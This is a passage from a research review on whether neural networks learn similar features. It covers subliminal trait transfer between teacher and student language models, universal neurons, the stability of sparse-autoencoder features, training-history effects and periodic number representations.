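It also covers only one small step, whereas real students take hundreds or thousands. And it doesn't strictly apply to the owl teacher, because Cloud and colleagues only gave that model an instruction and didn't change its weights.

They also demonstrated the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. Geoffrey Hinton and co-workers had earlier shown that a student could learn to recognize 3s without seeing any, by imitating all of a teacher's output scores on the other digits. Those scores include how much each image resembles a 3, so the student does receive some information about 3s. Cloud and colleagues never showed their student a handwritten digit, and they left the scores for the ten digits out of its training. It still learned to classify digits by imitating other outputs that depended on the same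 weights.

### What the student learns

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that does cover teachers given an instruction. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. They found that telling a model to love cats has much the same effect as adding such a vector. Fine-tuning a student on the numbers the teacher generated then shifts the student's activity in a similar direction.

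To test this, they removed the vector from the teacher's activity while it wrote its numbers, and students acquired almost none of the preference. Undoing the shift in a student that had already learned the preference removed more than half of the effect. So the vector explains much of the transfer, but not all of it.

This would also explain why transfer between different models is rare. Adding a cat vector to a model changes its answers about cats, but it also has side effects on the numbers the model generates, which depend on how that model developed. Blank and colleagues took vectors from Qwen2.5 and OLMo-3 and tested whether each helped its own model predict the other model's output. The OLMo vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. This evidence is indirect because they did not train either model on the other's numbers in that test.

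### Low-rank adapters

Most of these experiments on open models used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight in a table *W*₀. LoRA leaves *W*₀ alone and trains a small addition to it:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here *B* has only *r* columns and *A* has only *r* rows, where *r* is called the rank, and α controls the size of the addition. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter has about 66,000.

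Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer depends heavily on LoRA rank. They trained Qwen2.5 students on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves. At rank 2, 1% of the students' answers about their favourite animal contained "wolf". This rose to 50% at rank 32 and fell to 10% at rank 512, close to the original model's 9%. The best rank differed between animals, and the effect disappeared under full fine-tuning.

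Transfer also depended on the wording around the numbers. Qwen normally receives a hidden introduction that begins "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud." Students trained with this introduction mostly lost the preference when Nief and colleagues tested them without it. When the introduction named ChatGPT and OpenAI instead in both training and testing, the rate for wolves at rank 8 rose from 21% to 98%. The preference seems to have become tied to whatever text was present in both training and testing, particularly a name.

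Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA. They are right that it is fragile. For example, they found no transfer in Llama 3.1, while Blank and colleagues found some. But LoRA can't be the whole explanation, because the digit classifier had no adapter. And even if the effect occurred only with LoRA, the student would still have acquired its preference from its teacher.

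Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, then found transfer under full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million weights that they taught to favour dogs or lions. The result depended on the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights. Full fine-tuning succeeded with plain gradient descent, which uses one step size for all weights, though less well than LoRA did. It failed at all eight learning rates they tried with AdamW, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

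This contradicts Blank and colleagues, who found no transfer with plain gradient descent even when they used LoRA. The learning rate may explain the difference, because with LoRA, Tang and colleagues had to set it several hundred times higher for plain gradient descent than for AdamW. But Blank and colleagues say they could not reproduce another reported success using its settings.

The students that acquired the preference in this experiment also became much worse at predicting ordinary text. The typical probability they assigned to the correct next token fell by a factor of between 3 and 55. Full fine-tuning can therefore pass on a trait, but here it left those students too impaired to be useful as language models.

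### Transfer without shared starting weights

Tang and colleagues mainly wanted to know which properties a teacher and student must share for a trait to transfer. They fine-tuned teachers on sentences such as "My favorite animal is the dog", had them generate lists of numbers, and trained each student on 10,000 lists. They then measured the probability that a student would complete similar sentences with the teacher's animal. For each student, they trained a matched control with the same settings on numbers from a model that had not been fine-tuned.

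To separate the effects of starting weights and data order, Tang and colleagues planned to use a published set of Pythia models in which one or both varied. One group of models was labelled as having different starting weights but the same data order. When they checked, the weights did differ at the very start, but by the first saved step something had replaced them with those of the original Pythia-160M. Evidence of this remained in the final models. Training only shrinks the rows of weights for tokens that never occur in the training data, and some of these rows still pointed in the same direction as the original's. Anyone relying on the labels would have treated closely related models as unrelated, so Tang and colleagues trained their own models instead.

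Transfer occurred in every condition, including between models that shared neither starting weights nor data order. A repeat of the experiment used OLMo models of about a billion weights and varied the text collection itself.

| Model family | What teacher and student share | Runs | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Everything (same model) | 6,000 | 97% | 35.3 |
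| Pythia | Starting weights, not data order | 12,120 | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia | Data order, not starting weights | 6,000 | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia | Neither | 26,879 | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo | Everything (same model) | 1,050 | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo | Starting weights, not text collection | 2,100 | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo | Text collection, not starting weights | 1,050 | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo | Neither | 2,100 | 37% | 2.5 |

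Transfer also occurred between Pythia models of different sizes (a median of 1.9 points) and between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures (2.5 points).

### What the medians leave out

The medians in the table cover only the successful runs. For each pairing of a teacher's base model with a student's, Tang and colleagues trained students under dozens of settings, with a control for each. They counted a run as successful only if the student gave the animal a higher probability than every control in that pairing, across all settings. For the Pythia group that shared neither property, the median of 0.8 points is based on the 5,010 runs that passed and leaves out the 21,869 that did not.

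Tang and colleagues used this procedure because they wanted to know whether transfer ever occurs, and an average over many unsuitable settings could hide it. To check that the successes weren't luck, they shuffled the labels of the treated students and the controls 20,000 times. In 95% of the shuffles, at most 586 runs in that group passed, far below the actual 5,010. The effect is real, but it is small and usually absent.

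The medians are less useful for ranking the groups, partly because they mix four animals in different proportions and gains were much larger for dogs than for pigs. Dogs account for more than half of the runs in the group that shared only starting weights, but only a quarter in the group that shared neither property. For dogs alone, the four Pythia medians are 49.0, 10.4, 3.3 and 5.6 points, which reverses the order of the last two groups.

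Tang and colleagues therefore also compared the groups using all runs, with animals and settings matched. In Pythia, models with the same starting weights transferred more than models with different starting weights. Models that shared only the data order did not have a significantly higher average gain than models that shared neither data order nor starting weights.

In OLMo, transfer within a single model was again the strongest, but shared starting weights gave no detectable advantage when the training text differed. The Pythia models with shared starting weights were also trained on the same text, only in a different order. Training the OLMo models on different text may have erased more of what they had in common at the start, but it is hard to tell with only three text collections and one animal, elephants.

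All of these pairs had something in common. Even the Pythia models that shared "neither" property had the same architecture, tokenizer and training text. The three OLMo text collections all draw on Common Crawl, and Pythia and OLMo have similar tokenizers. Tang and colleagues showed that no single one of these shared properties is necessary, but a pair with nothing in common might still fail to pass on a trait.

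### What carries the preference

Transfer between models would be less surprising if the signal in the numbers were simple. To test whether it is, Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's lists. They then filled new lists with numbers drawn at random according to those frequencies, so that their order no longer meant anything. In Pythia, students trained on the new lists still acquired 40 to 92% as much of the preference as students trained on the teacher's own lists, compared with 5 to 36% in OLMo. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers across lists removed most of the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, so the signal seems to take different forms in different models.

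Tang and colleagues also tried a form of distillation in which the student writes ordinary text and learns from the teacher's full list of probabilities for each next token. Preferences passed between models in 26 of 30 pairings across sizes and families, and students that shared the teacher's base model had no consistent advantage. But the full list includes the teacher's probability for the word "bear" at every position, even when the text never mentions bears. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing animal names sharply reduced the transfer, and almost none remained from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M. Much of the transfer therefore relied on words that have the same meaning in both models, which makes it a weak counterexample to Cloud and colleagues' claim about unrelated data.

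### Transfer as evidence of kinship

If subliminal learning worked only between related models, it would be a convenient test of whether two models are related. One could train a copy of the suspected relative on numbers generated by a teacher that prefers owls, then check whether the copy had picked up that preference. Cloud and colleagues reasoned in roughly this way about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

Tang and colleagues' results make that inference much weaker. In Pythia, a run within one model was about five times as likely to beat every control as a run between models that shared neither starting weights nor data order. In OLMo, it was a little over twice as likely. Shared starting weights alone multiplied the success rate by 2.5 in Pythia and made practically no difference in OLMo. These comparisons are rough because the groups used different settings and animals, but a large gain is at best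 moderate evidence that two models are related, and a small gain is hardly evidence at all.

Failed transfer is no more informative than successful transfer. Tang and colleagues retrained Pythia-160M with the same starting weights, data order and version of the training software. The two models should be nearly identical, but transfer between them was only about as strong as between models trained on the data in different orders. Preferences barely transferred even from Pythia's early checkpoints to copies of those same checkpoints.

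Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other, which complicates its use as a test of kinship, since kinship is symmetric. Another retrained copy of Pythia-160M passed its preference for dogs strongly to the original, but transfer in the other direction was weak. Tang and colleagues found that the ability to pass on a preference and the ability to acquire one develop separately during training, so a weak result may only mean that one model is a poor teacher or a poor student.

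Traits transferred between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which is consistent with both models starting from the same checkpoint. That explanation is more plausible because traits did not transfer between other pairs of GPT models. Settling whether the two share a checkpoint would still require a test of the weights or a statement from OpenAI.

### Horizontal gene transfer

Subliminal learning also makes it hard to infer a trait's origin from a correct family tree. The owl teacher and its student are both copies of one base model, which shows no special preference for owls. The preference arose once, in the teacher, and the student acquired it from there. But a tree based on weights shows the two models as siblings with a trait that their parent lacked, so a biologist who saw only the tree would conclude that the trait had arisen twice.

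Bacteria present the same problem because they inherit most of their genes from a parent cell but can also pick up genes from other bacteria, often on small rings of DNA called plasmids. This horizontal gene transfer is one way that antibiotic resistance spreads between species, and it gives a gene a different family tree from the cells that carry it. Two copies of a resistance gene in distantly related species can be homologous even though the last common ancestor of those species didn't have the gene. Biologists call such copies xenologs, and the owl preferences of the teacher and student are related in much the same way.

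The comparison fails because the two processes transfer different things. A bacterium receives a stretch of DNA, and biologists can often identify the source by comparing sequences. The student model receives the teacher's outputs but none of its weights. It has to reproduce the trait by adjusting its own weights, so the two models may have no matching part.

The effect of kinship also differs. Almost all living things use the same genetic code, so a resistance gene can work in a bacterium only distantly related to its source. But a model passes on a preference through lists of numbers best when the recipient is a copy of the same model. In this respect, subliminal learning is more like homologous recombination, in which a bacterium replaces a stretch of its DNA with a similar stretch from another cell. This happens more readily between close relatives because the two stretches have to match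 well enough to pair up.

A gene is also a separate unit that a bacterium either acquires or doesn't, whereas a student's preference changes by degrees. The theorem concerns the teacher's whole change in weights and doesn't separate one trait from another. The transfer can still be quite specific in practice. When Tang and colleagues tested students on ten animals, the probability of the teacher's favourite rose by 29 to 47 percentage points, while the combined probability of the other nine fell slightly. But someone who distils a model for its skill at mathematics can't transfer only that skill, the way a geneticist can transfer a single gene.

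## Same data, different random seeds: which features recur

Researchers usually test the universality hypothesis by training the same architecture again on the same data with a new random seed. This rules out inherited weights as the cause of recurring features, but the networks still share their data and design.

By Gould's test, a feature that recurs across seeds is a case of parallelism, because the same machinery produced it each time. Training a hundred networks with different seeds would show how reliably one training recipe produces the feature, but the networks would count as only one case in judging whether other recipes produce it.

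A feature that fails to recur is more informative than one that recurs. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, assume that a new seed is the smallest change one can make to a model, so the similarity between models trained from different seeds is a rough upper limit on the similarity to expect after larger changes.

### Matching units one to one

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four networks based on AlexNet on ImageNet, each from a different initialization. Each network classified between 58.6% and 58.9% of the test images correctly. They recorded each unit's activity across these images and correlated it with the activity of every unit in the same layer of another network. They paired the units first by letting several share a partner, and then by requiring a different partner for each.

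Some units had counterparts with correlations close to 1. For others, the best match had a correlation of only about 0.3. Li and colleagues concluded that the networks share a core of features, but each also learns some that the others lack. The matches were closest in the first layer and poorest in the fourth.

A unit can lack a counterpart even when the other network encodes the same information. In an example from Li and colleagues, one network represents human faces with six units and another with five. Both may cover the same range of faces, but one of the six units will have no counterpart. They found that networks often learn the same subspace, meaning all the weighted combinations of a few directions, but learn different directions within it.

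Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, compared subspaces more strictly and found much less similarity. In their method, a unit *x* in one network passes if some weighted sum of units in the other network comes close enough to its activity:

$$\min_{\lambda}\Bigl\lVert z_x-\sum_{y\in Y}\lambda_y z_y\Bigr\rVert\le\varepsilon\,\lVert z_x\rVert$$

*z* is a unit's list of activities across the images, *Y* is a set of units in the other network, and ε is the tolerance. The procedure starts with every unit in a layer of both networks and deletes those that fail the test until all the rest pass. The similarity score is the fraction of units left.

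This fraction was almost zero for most convolutional layers of deep networks. It was higher near the input and sometimes near the output. Wang and colleagues attribute this to both networks receiving the same images and having to produce the same answers.

This result partly reflects how strict the test is. Suppose the best weighted sum has a correlation of 0.8 with a unit's activity. If we ignore the averages, the part it misses is √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 times as long as the original. The unit fails at a tolerance of 0.5, even though the other network predicts 64% of its variance. Each deletion also leaves fewer units for approximating the rest, so one failure can cause others. CKA has the opposite bias, since a few strong directions can produce a high score. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the networks really differ or subspace matching is a poor measure.

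### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues looked for matching neurons in five copies of GPT-2 medium trained from different seeds. A neuron here is a hidden unit in the small network inside each transformer block. They ran 100 million tokens of text through all five copies and, for each neuron in one copy, found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four.

With 98,304 neurons to choose from, the best match may look good by chance. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search after replacing the neurons in each layer with random mixtures of them. The excess correlation of neuron *i* is the difference between the two results, averaged over the set *M* of other models:

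$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\Bigl(\max_{j\in N(m)}\rho_{i,j}-\max_{j\in N_R(m)}\bar\rho_{i,j}\Bigr)$$

Here ρ is the correlation with a real neuron in model *m*, and ρ with a bar is the correlation with a random mixture.

In an invented example, a neuron that responds after commas might have an average best correlation of 0.85 with real neurons and 0.25 with mixtures, an excess of 0.6. Another neuron might have correlations of 0.7 and 0.5, an excess of only 0.2. The other models encode much of what the second neuron does, but no single neuron in them matches it much better than a random mixture does.

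Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 neurons (about 1.3%) met this criterion, compared with 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small.

They say that no principled threshold exists, and the choice matters a great deal. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applied a similar measure to five seeds of GPT-2 small three quarters of the way through training. They found that 11.3% of neurons were universal at a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% at 0.5 and 2.4% at 0.6. (They compared models two at a time, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those of Gurnee and colleagues.)

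Most universal neurons are easy to describe. Some respond to text about Canada or Japan, and others to plurals or to a token's position in the text. GPT-2 medium has universal neurons for 18 of the 26 letters, each responding to its letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. The most common kind responds to one particular word or part of a word. All five models use the same tokenizer, so they receive the same word parts. A model with a different tokenizer might never receive some of them, and comparing seeds can't show which of these neurons would also appear in such a model.

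Nandan and colleagues also switched off the universal neurons, which changed the models' predictions substantially. Switching off all the others instead reportedly changed them very little. That would mean GPT-2 small barely needs about 95% of these neurons, which is hard to believe, and the experiment should be repeated before anyone relies on it. The weaker claim that universal neurons matter more than their numbers suggest is plausible, since Gurnee and colleagues found that they tend to have unusually large weights.

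The low share of universal neurons is not strong evidence against the universality hypothesis. A feature may be a direction that involves many neurons, in which case two models could share it without having any matching neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders: differences in the tool

Researchers often look for such directions with a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a small second network that they train on the activity *h* of one layer of the model they want to study:

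$$z=\sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\mathrm{dec}}z+b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the activity into a much longer list *z*, and the function σ makes most of its entries zero. The TopK version keeps only the *k* largest entries. The decoder then rebuilds the original activity from the few nonzero entries. Each entry is supposed to correspond to one feature, whose direction is a column of *W*<sub>dec</sub>.

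An SAE also starts from random weights, so it has its own seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with different seeds on the same layer of the same Pythia-160M model, using the same text in the same order. Each SAE had 32,768 features. They matched the features one to one by cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a pair as shared if the two features were matched both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

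Only 42% of the features were shared. Larger SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in the other eight. Many of the unmatched features had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

The SAEs all described the same network, so none of these differences came from the network. This makes it harder to compare two networks using SAEs. Suppose an SAE trained on one GPT-2 seed shares 40% of its features with an SAE trained on another. The networks might differ a lot, or they might be practically identical and two SAEs never share more than 40% of their features, even when trained on the same network. To tell which, researchers need at least two SAEs for each network, so that they can compare the overlap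 between networks with the overlap within one.

SAEs can also make features look more similar than they are. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, the team's collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. Other researchers had used this collection to match features between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think the matching probably succeeded because of the common seed. If so, part of the similarity came from the SAEs' shared starting weights, an influence that researchers try to exclude when they compare networks.

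### Unstable features in shared subspaces

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of features were "stable", reappearing in at least 95% of the SAEs, and about 10% were "unstable", reappearing in at most 5%.

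Removing the stable features made the SAE much worse at reconstructing GPT-2's activity, while removing four times as many unstable features had only a small effect. The unstable features also tended to be more superficial. Automatically generated descriptions mentioned substrings for 38.9% of unstable features, compared with 11.3% of stable ones.

These percentages depend on the type of SAE. The table compares four types trained on the same layer, each with 16,384 features and about 60 active at a time.

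| Type of SAE | Variance in GPT-2's activity explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on total activity | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Someone who used the first type of SAE would conclude that GPT-2's features are highly reproducible, while someone who used TopK would be much less sure. The more stable SAEs in this comparison also explained less of the activity, so the most stable type isn't necessarily the best.

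Even the unstable features aren't random. Gerasimov and colleagues found that they occupy fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and that SAEs with different seeds use largely the same dimensions for them. An invented example shows how features can fail to match inside a subspace that matches perfectly. Two SAEs each use three features to cover the same three-dimensional space:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
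|---|---|---|---|
| First SAE | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Second SAE | (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) | (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) | (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) |

All these directions have length 1, so the cosine similarity between a feature of the first SAE and one of the second is the corresponding number in the second row. The highest is 2/3 (about 0.67), which is below the threshold of 0.7. By this measure the two SAEs have no features in common, although they describe the same space.

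Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial activity generated from 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of the features confined to a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds nearly always recovered the other 80, but a feature from the crowded plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowding can make features unstable, though as they say, it doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

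Li and colleagues had found much the same pattern in the networks themselves, which shared subspaces but used different directions within them. Some disagreements about universality may therefore arise because researchers count individual features when comparing subspaces would make more sense.

### When in training the similarity appears

In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) tested whether image classifiers become similar only as they approach a good solution, which would suggest that the task allows few good solutions. They compared the networks throughout training, mainly with the Procrustes method, which rotates one network's activity to fit the other's as closely as possible and then measures the correlation.

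Most of the alignment appeared within the first pass through the training data, while accuracy continued to improve long afterwards. Vision transformers showed the same pattern. In Pythia language models, alignment peaked after about 8 to 10 billion tokens, though the models kept getting better at predicting text up to 300 billion.

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the networks become similar mainly because they have the same inputs and architecture, not because they reach the same final solution. The alignment appears during the first epoch, which is good evidence that the final solution isn't the main cause, but much weaker evidence that the task doesn't matter. One epoch of ImageNet contains about 1.3 million labelled photographs, and a network can learn a lot about classifying them from a single pass. They also don't know when during that epoch the alignment appears, and they acknowledge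 that their measures might miss later changes.

They found the same early alignment between two networks that learned from ImageNet without labels. This shows that the alignment doesn't require labels, but both networks still learned the same task, recognizing altered versions of the same image. A more direct test would compare a network trained with labels to one trained without them on the same photographs. The effects of inputs and architecture are also hard to separate, because even untrained networks align well in their earliest layers. Measuring the effect of the data requires networks that share no training examples.

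The alignment between seeds also depends on the images used to measure it. Kapoor and colleagues showed ImageNet classifiers 17 sets of altered images, including sketches and silhouettes. The early layers stayed about as similar as before, but the deeper layers diverged, especially on the sets where the classifiers did badly. Two networks that look alike on ordinary photographs may therefore have learned different features.

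Networks can also reach a similar result by different routes. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared the development of four language models trained from different seeds. Maps of the models' internal structure had the same overall shape, including a "fin" formed by a group of spacing tokens. While the fin was forming, some tokens separated from the main body in two of the models but not in the other two. The paper examined only the first seed closely, so the cause is unknown.

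### The same starting weights with a different history

Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, did nearly the reverse of a seed experiment, giving two networks identical starting weights and changing the order of their training. One network learned to classify the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same sequence. Mutlu measured the remaining difference between them as

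$$H=1-\frac{\mathrm{CKA}_{\mathrm{conv2}}+\mathrm{CKA}_{\mathrm{fc1}}}{2}$$

where the two CKA scores compare the networks' second convolutional layer and the hidden layer after it. A score of 0 means that CKA finds no difference.

Mutlu ran 20 pairs and counted a pair as matched once both networks were at least 97% accurate and within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Sixteen pairs met this standard within 10,000 training steps. Their average difference score was still 0.139, and the two networks in a pair gave different answers for about 3% of the images. By the end, each network was wrong on about 1.5% of the images, so the two apparently made most of their mistakes on different images.

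More training together didn't remove the difference. In five pairs that Mutlu trained for 50,000 steps, the score was 0.153 after 10,000 steps and 0.190 at the end. The difference also didn't depend on the networks learning different digits first. When both networks learned all ten digits but one started with upright images and the other with images turned by 90 degrees, the matched pairs averaged 0.162.

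The networks still contained nearly the same information about the digits. Mutlu trained new classifiers on the hidden layer of each network, and with 500 examples per digit their accuracies differed by only 0.09 percentage points on average. The networks seem to differ mainly in how they arrange the information.

This single-author study used small networks trained on MNIST, so it can't show how much training history matters in large models. It is also hard to say whether a score of 0.14 is large, because Mutlu did not include pairs with different seeds and the same task order. If such pairs also scored about 0.14, the reversed training would have erased any similarity due to the shared starting weights. If they scored much higher, Mutlu's networks would have kept some of that similarity.

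## Number features: a similarity traced to the training text

Networks that differ only in their random seed still share their training data, so any feature they have in common may come from that data. One way to test this is to alter the data and see whether the feature changes. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for the features that language models use to represent numbers.

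Many of these features are periodic, meaning they repeat at regular intervals along the number line. A feature with period 10, for instance, has similar values for 7, 17 and 27. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), found periodic features in transformers and showed that the models rely on them when adding.

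### How to find a period

The Llama 3 tokenizer has a single token for each whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that uses it has a separate embedding, or list of values, for each of these numbers. The model receives 347 as one unit, with no indication that the number ends in 7.

Fu and colleagues look for periods with a Fourier transform:

$$F_\nu=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x_n\,e^{-2\pi i\nu n}$$

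Here *x*ₙ is the embedding of the number *n*, *N* is how many numbers there are, and ν is the frequency, which is 1/10 for a period of 10. The exponential turns like a clock hand, covering a fraction ν of a full circle each time *n* goes up by 1. If the embedding repeats with the same period as the hand, the terms point the same way and add up; otherwise they mostly cancel. The squared length of *F* is the power at that frequency, and a spike is a frequency with much more power than its neighbours.

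Suppose there are only 20 numbers, 0 to 19, and each embedding is a single value. The numbers 0 and 10 have the value 1, and the rest have the value 0. At period 10, the hand makes one full turn between 0 and 10. The two terms point the same way and add up to 2, so the power is 2²/20 = 0.2. At period 20, the hand makes only half a turn, so the terms cancel and the power is 0. At period 5 it makes two full turns, and at period 2 it makes five, so the power is again 0.2. A list in which only the multiples of ten stand out therefore has spikes at periods 10, 5 and 2 (and at 3⅓ and 2½).

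### Spikes without a model

Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined. These included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3 and recurrent models such as Mamba and xLSTM, which read text one token at a time and keep a running summary. The spikes also appeared in GloVe and FastText, two older sets of word vectors that give each word one fixed list of values based on the words that appear near it in the training text.

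*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) reported that the 63 strongest frequencies in the number embeddings were the same in eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. Random tokens showed no such agreement. The researchers suggest that a match this close could be evidence that the models' architecture and training method produce the representation.

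However, Fu and colleagues also applied the transform to the count of each number in the training text, and found the same spikes without using a model. Agreement between models on these periods is therefore weak evidence about architecture, because the models could have learned the periods from the text.

The text has these periods because people prefer round numbers. Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, analysed 1.7 million numbers in a collection of British English and found that round numbers are more common than others of similar size. One likely reason is that people round other numbers to them, as when a speaker says "100" for a crowd of 103. Customs also contribute, such as selling things in packs of ten and celebrating 50th anniversaries.

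### Reading the last digit

A spike shows only that a period is present somewhere in the embeddings. Fu and colleagues also tested whether a simple classifier, called a linear probe, could use the embedding to find a number's remainder after division by the period. For period 10, the remainder is the last digit. The probe computes a weighted sum of the embedding's values for each possible remainder and picks the remainder with the highest sum. They trained it on some of the numbers, tested it on the rest, and scored it with Cohen's kappa:

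$$\kappa=\frac{a-1/T}{1-1/T}$$

Here *a* is the probe's accuracy, *T* is the period and 1/*T* is the accuracy of random guessing. As a percentage, κ is 0 for guessing and 100 for a perfect probe. A κ of 85.4 at period 10 means the probe gets the last digit right about 87% of the time.

The researchers then trained several networks of roughly 300 million weights (somewhat fewer for the LSTM) on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. The LSTM, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are all recurrent designs; the LSTM dates from 1997, and the other two are recent. Muon is a newer optimizer than AdamW.

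| Network | κ for the last digit, trained with Muon | κ for the last digit, trained with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | – | about 0 |

All four had the spikes, and the LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer. Fu and colleagues trained the LSTM only with AdamW, so the fairest comparison is with the transformer's AdamW score of 72.1, and the gap is still very large. The choice of optimizer made some difference to the other networks, but neither optimizer was consistently better.

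The example with 20 numbers shows how an embedding can have spikes without a readable last digit. Its values separate the multiples of ten from everything else, but 3 and 7 have the same value. The best possible classifier would get only 4 of the 20 numbers right, which is a κ of 11. Raw number frequencies have much the same problem. They show that 40 is common, but not whether a rarer number ends in 3 or 7, and the probe did no better than chance on these frequencies.

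Embeddings can also have spikes but vary too much among numbers with the same last digit for a linear classifier to identify that digit. In a construction by Fu and colleagues, each number gets the value 5*r* + *Bm*, where *r* is its last digit and *m* is the rest of the number, so 347 has *r* = 7 and *m* = 34. With *B* = 0.03, all numbers that end in 7 have values between 35 and 38, well away from the others. With *B* = 31, 347 has the value 1,089, which falls between the values for 350 (1,085) and 351 (1,090). No linear classifier can then do much better than guessing, although the power at period 10 is exactly the same as with *B* = 0.03.

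How well a probe can do depends largely on the ratio

$$\max_v\ \frac{v^{\mathsf T}S_B\,v}{v^{\mathsf T}S_W\,v}$$

where *v* is a direction in the embedding, *S*<sub>B</sub> measures how far apart the averages for the ten last digits are, and *S*<sub>W</sub> measures how much numbers with the same last digit differ. The Fourier power depends only on *S*<sub>B</sub>. In the LSTM, the ratio was about a hundred times smaller than in the transformer.

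A spike is necessary for this probe, though. If there is no power at period 10 or at the shorter periods that divide it evenly, the averages for all ten digits are identical. The probe uses logistic regression, which can't separate groups with the same average. (Fu and colleagues' theorem covers all linear probes, which is slightly too broad, because some other linear classifiers can beat chance when the groups are lopsided.)

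A linear probe can score low even when the embeddings contain the information. A number's last digit determines its remainder after division by 5, yet the transformer's κ for period 5 was only 63.5, or about 71% correct, compared with 87% for the last digit. The embeddings therefore contained more information about period 5 than a linear probe could find.

The LSTM seems to have failed because it lacked residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. A 4-layer version did no better than the 12-layer one, but κ for the last digit rose to 39 when Fu and colleagues added these connections. Transformers have them as standard. The last digit can therefore be readable in two networks partly because engineers reused a design element, even when one network is a transformer and the other is recurrent.

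### Changing the training text

Fu and colleagues trained the same transformer on altered versions of the text to find out what in the text produces each feature. In other runs, they left the text unchanged but limited how much of it the model could see at once.

| Change | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers visible at once | 77.2 |
| Only 64 tokens visible at once | 72.0 |
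| At most one number visible at once | 45.0 |
| Only two tokens visible at once | 40.6 |
| Numbers replaced by a sequence from other documents | 28.8 |
| Every number redrawn at random according to its frequency | about 0 |

The spikes at 2, 5 and 10 survived all of these changes. In the last and most informative one, Fu and colleagues replaced each number with one drawn at random according to the frequencies in the original text. The number 40 was therefore as common as before, but it could replace any number. A model could learn only how common 40 was from this text, and that was enough to produce the spikes.

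This shows that frequencies are enough to produce the spikes, but not that they are the only source in a model trained on ordinary text. Testing whether they are would require the opposite change, making all numbers equally common while keeping them in suitable contexts. Fu and colleagues did not try this.

The last digit became unreadable when the numbers were random, so models must learn it from context. Both the surrounding words and other numbers seem to help. A model whose context held only one number at a time still reached a κ of 45.0, which it must have learned from the words. Replacing the numbers with a sequence from other documents kept realistic runs of numbers but broke their connection to the words, and κ fell to 28.8. The size of each contribution is less certain, because a context with fewer numbers also contains less of the surrounding text.

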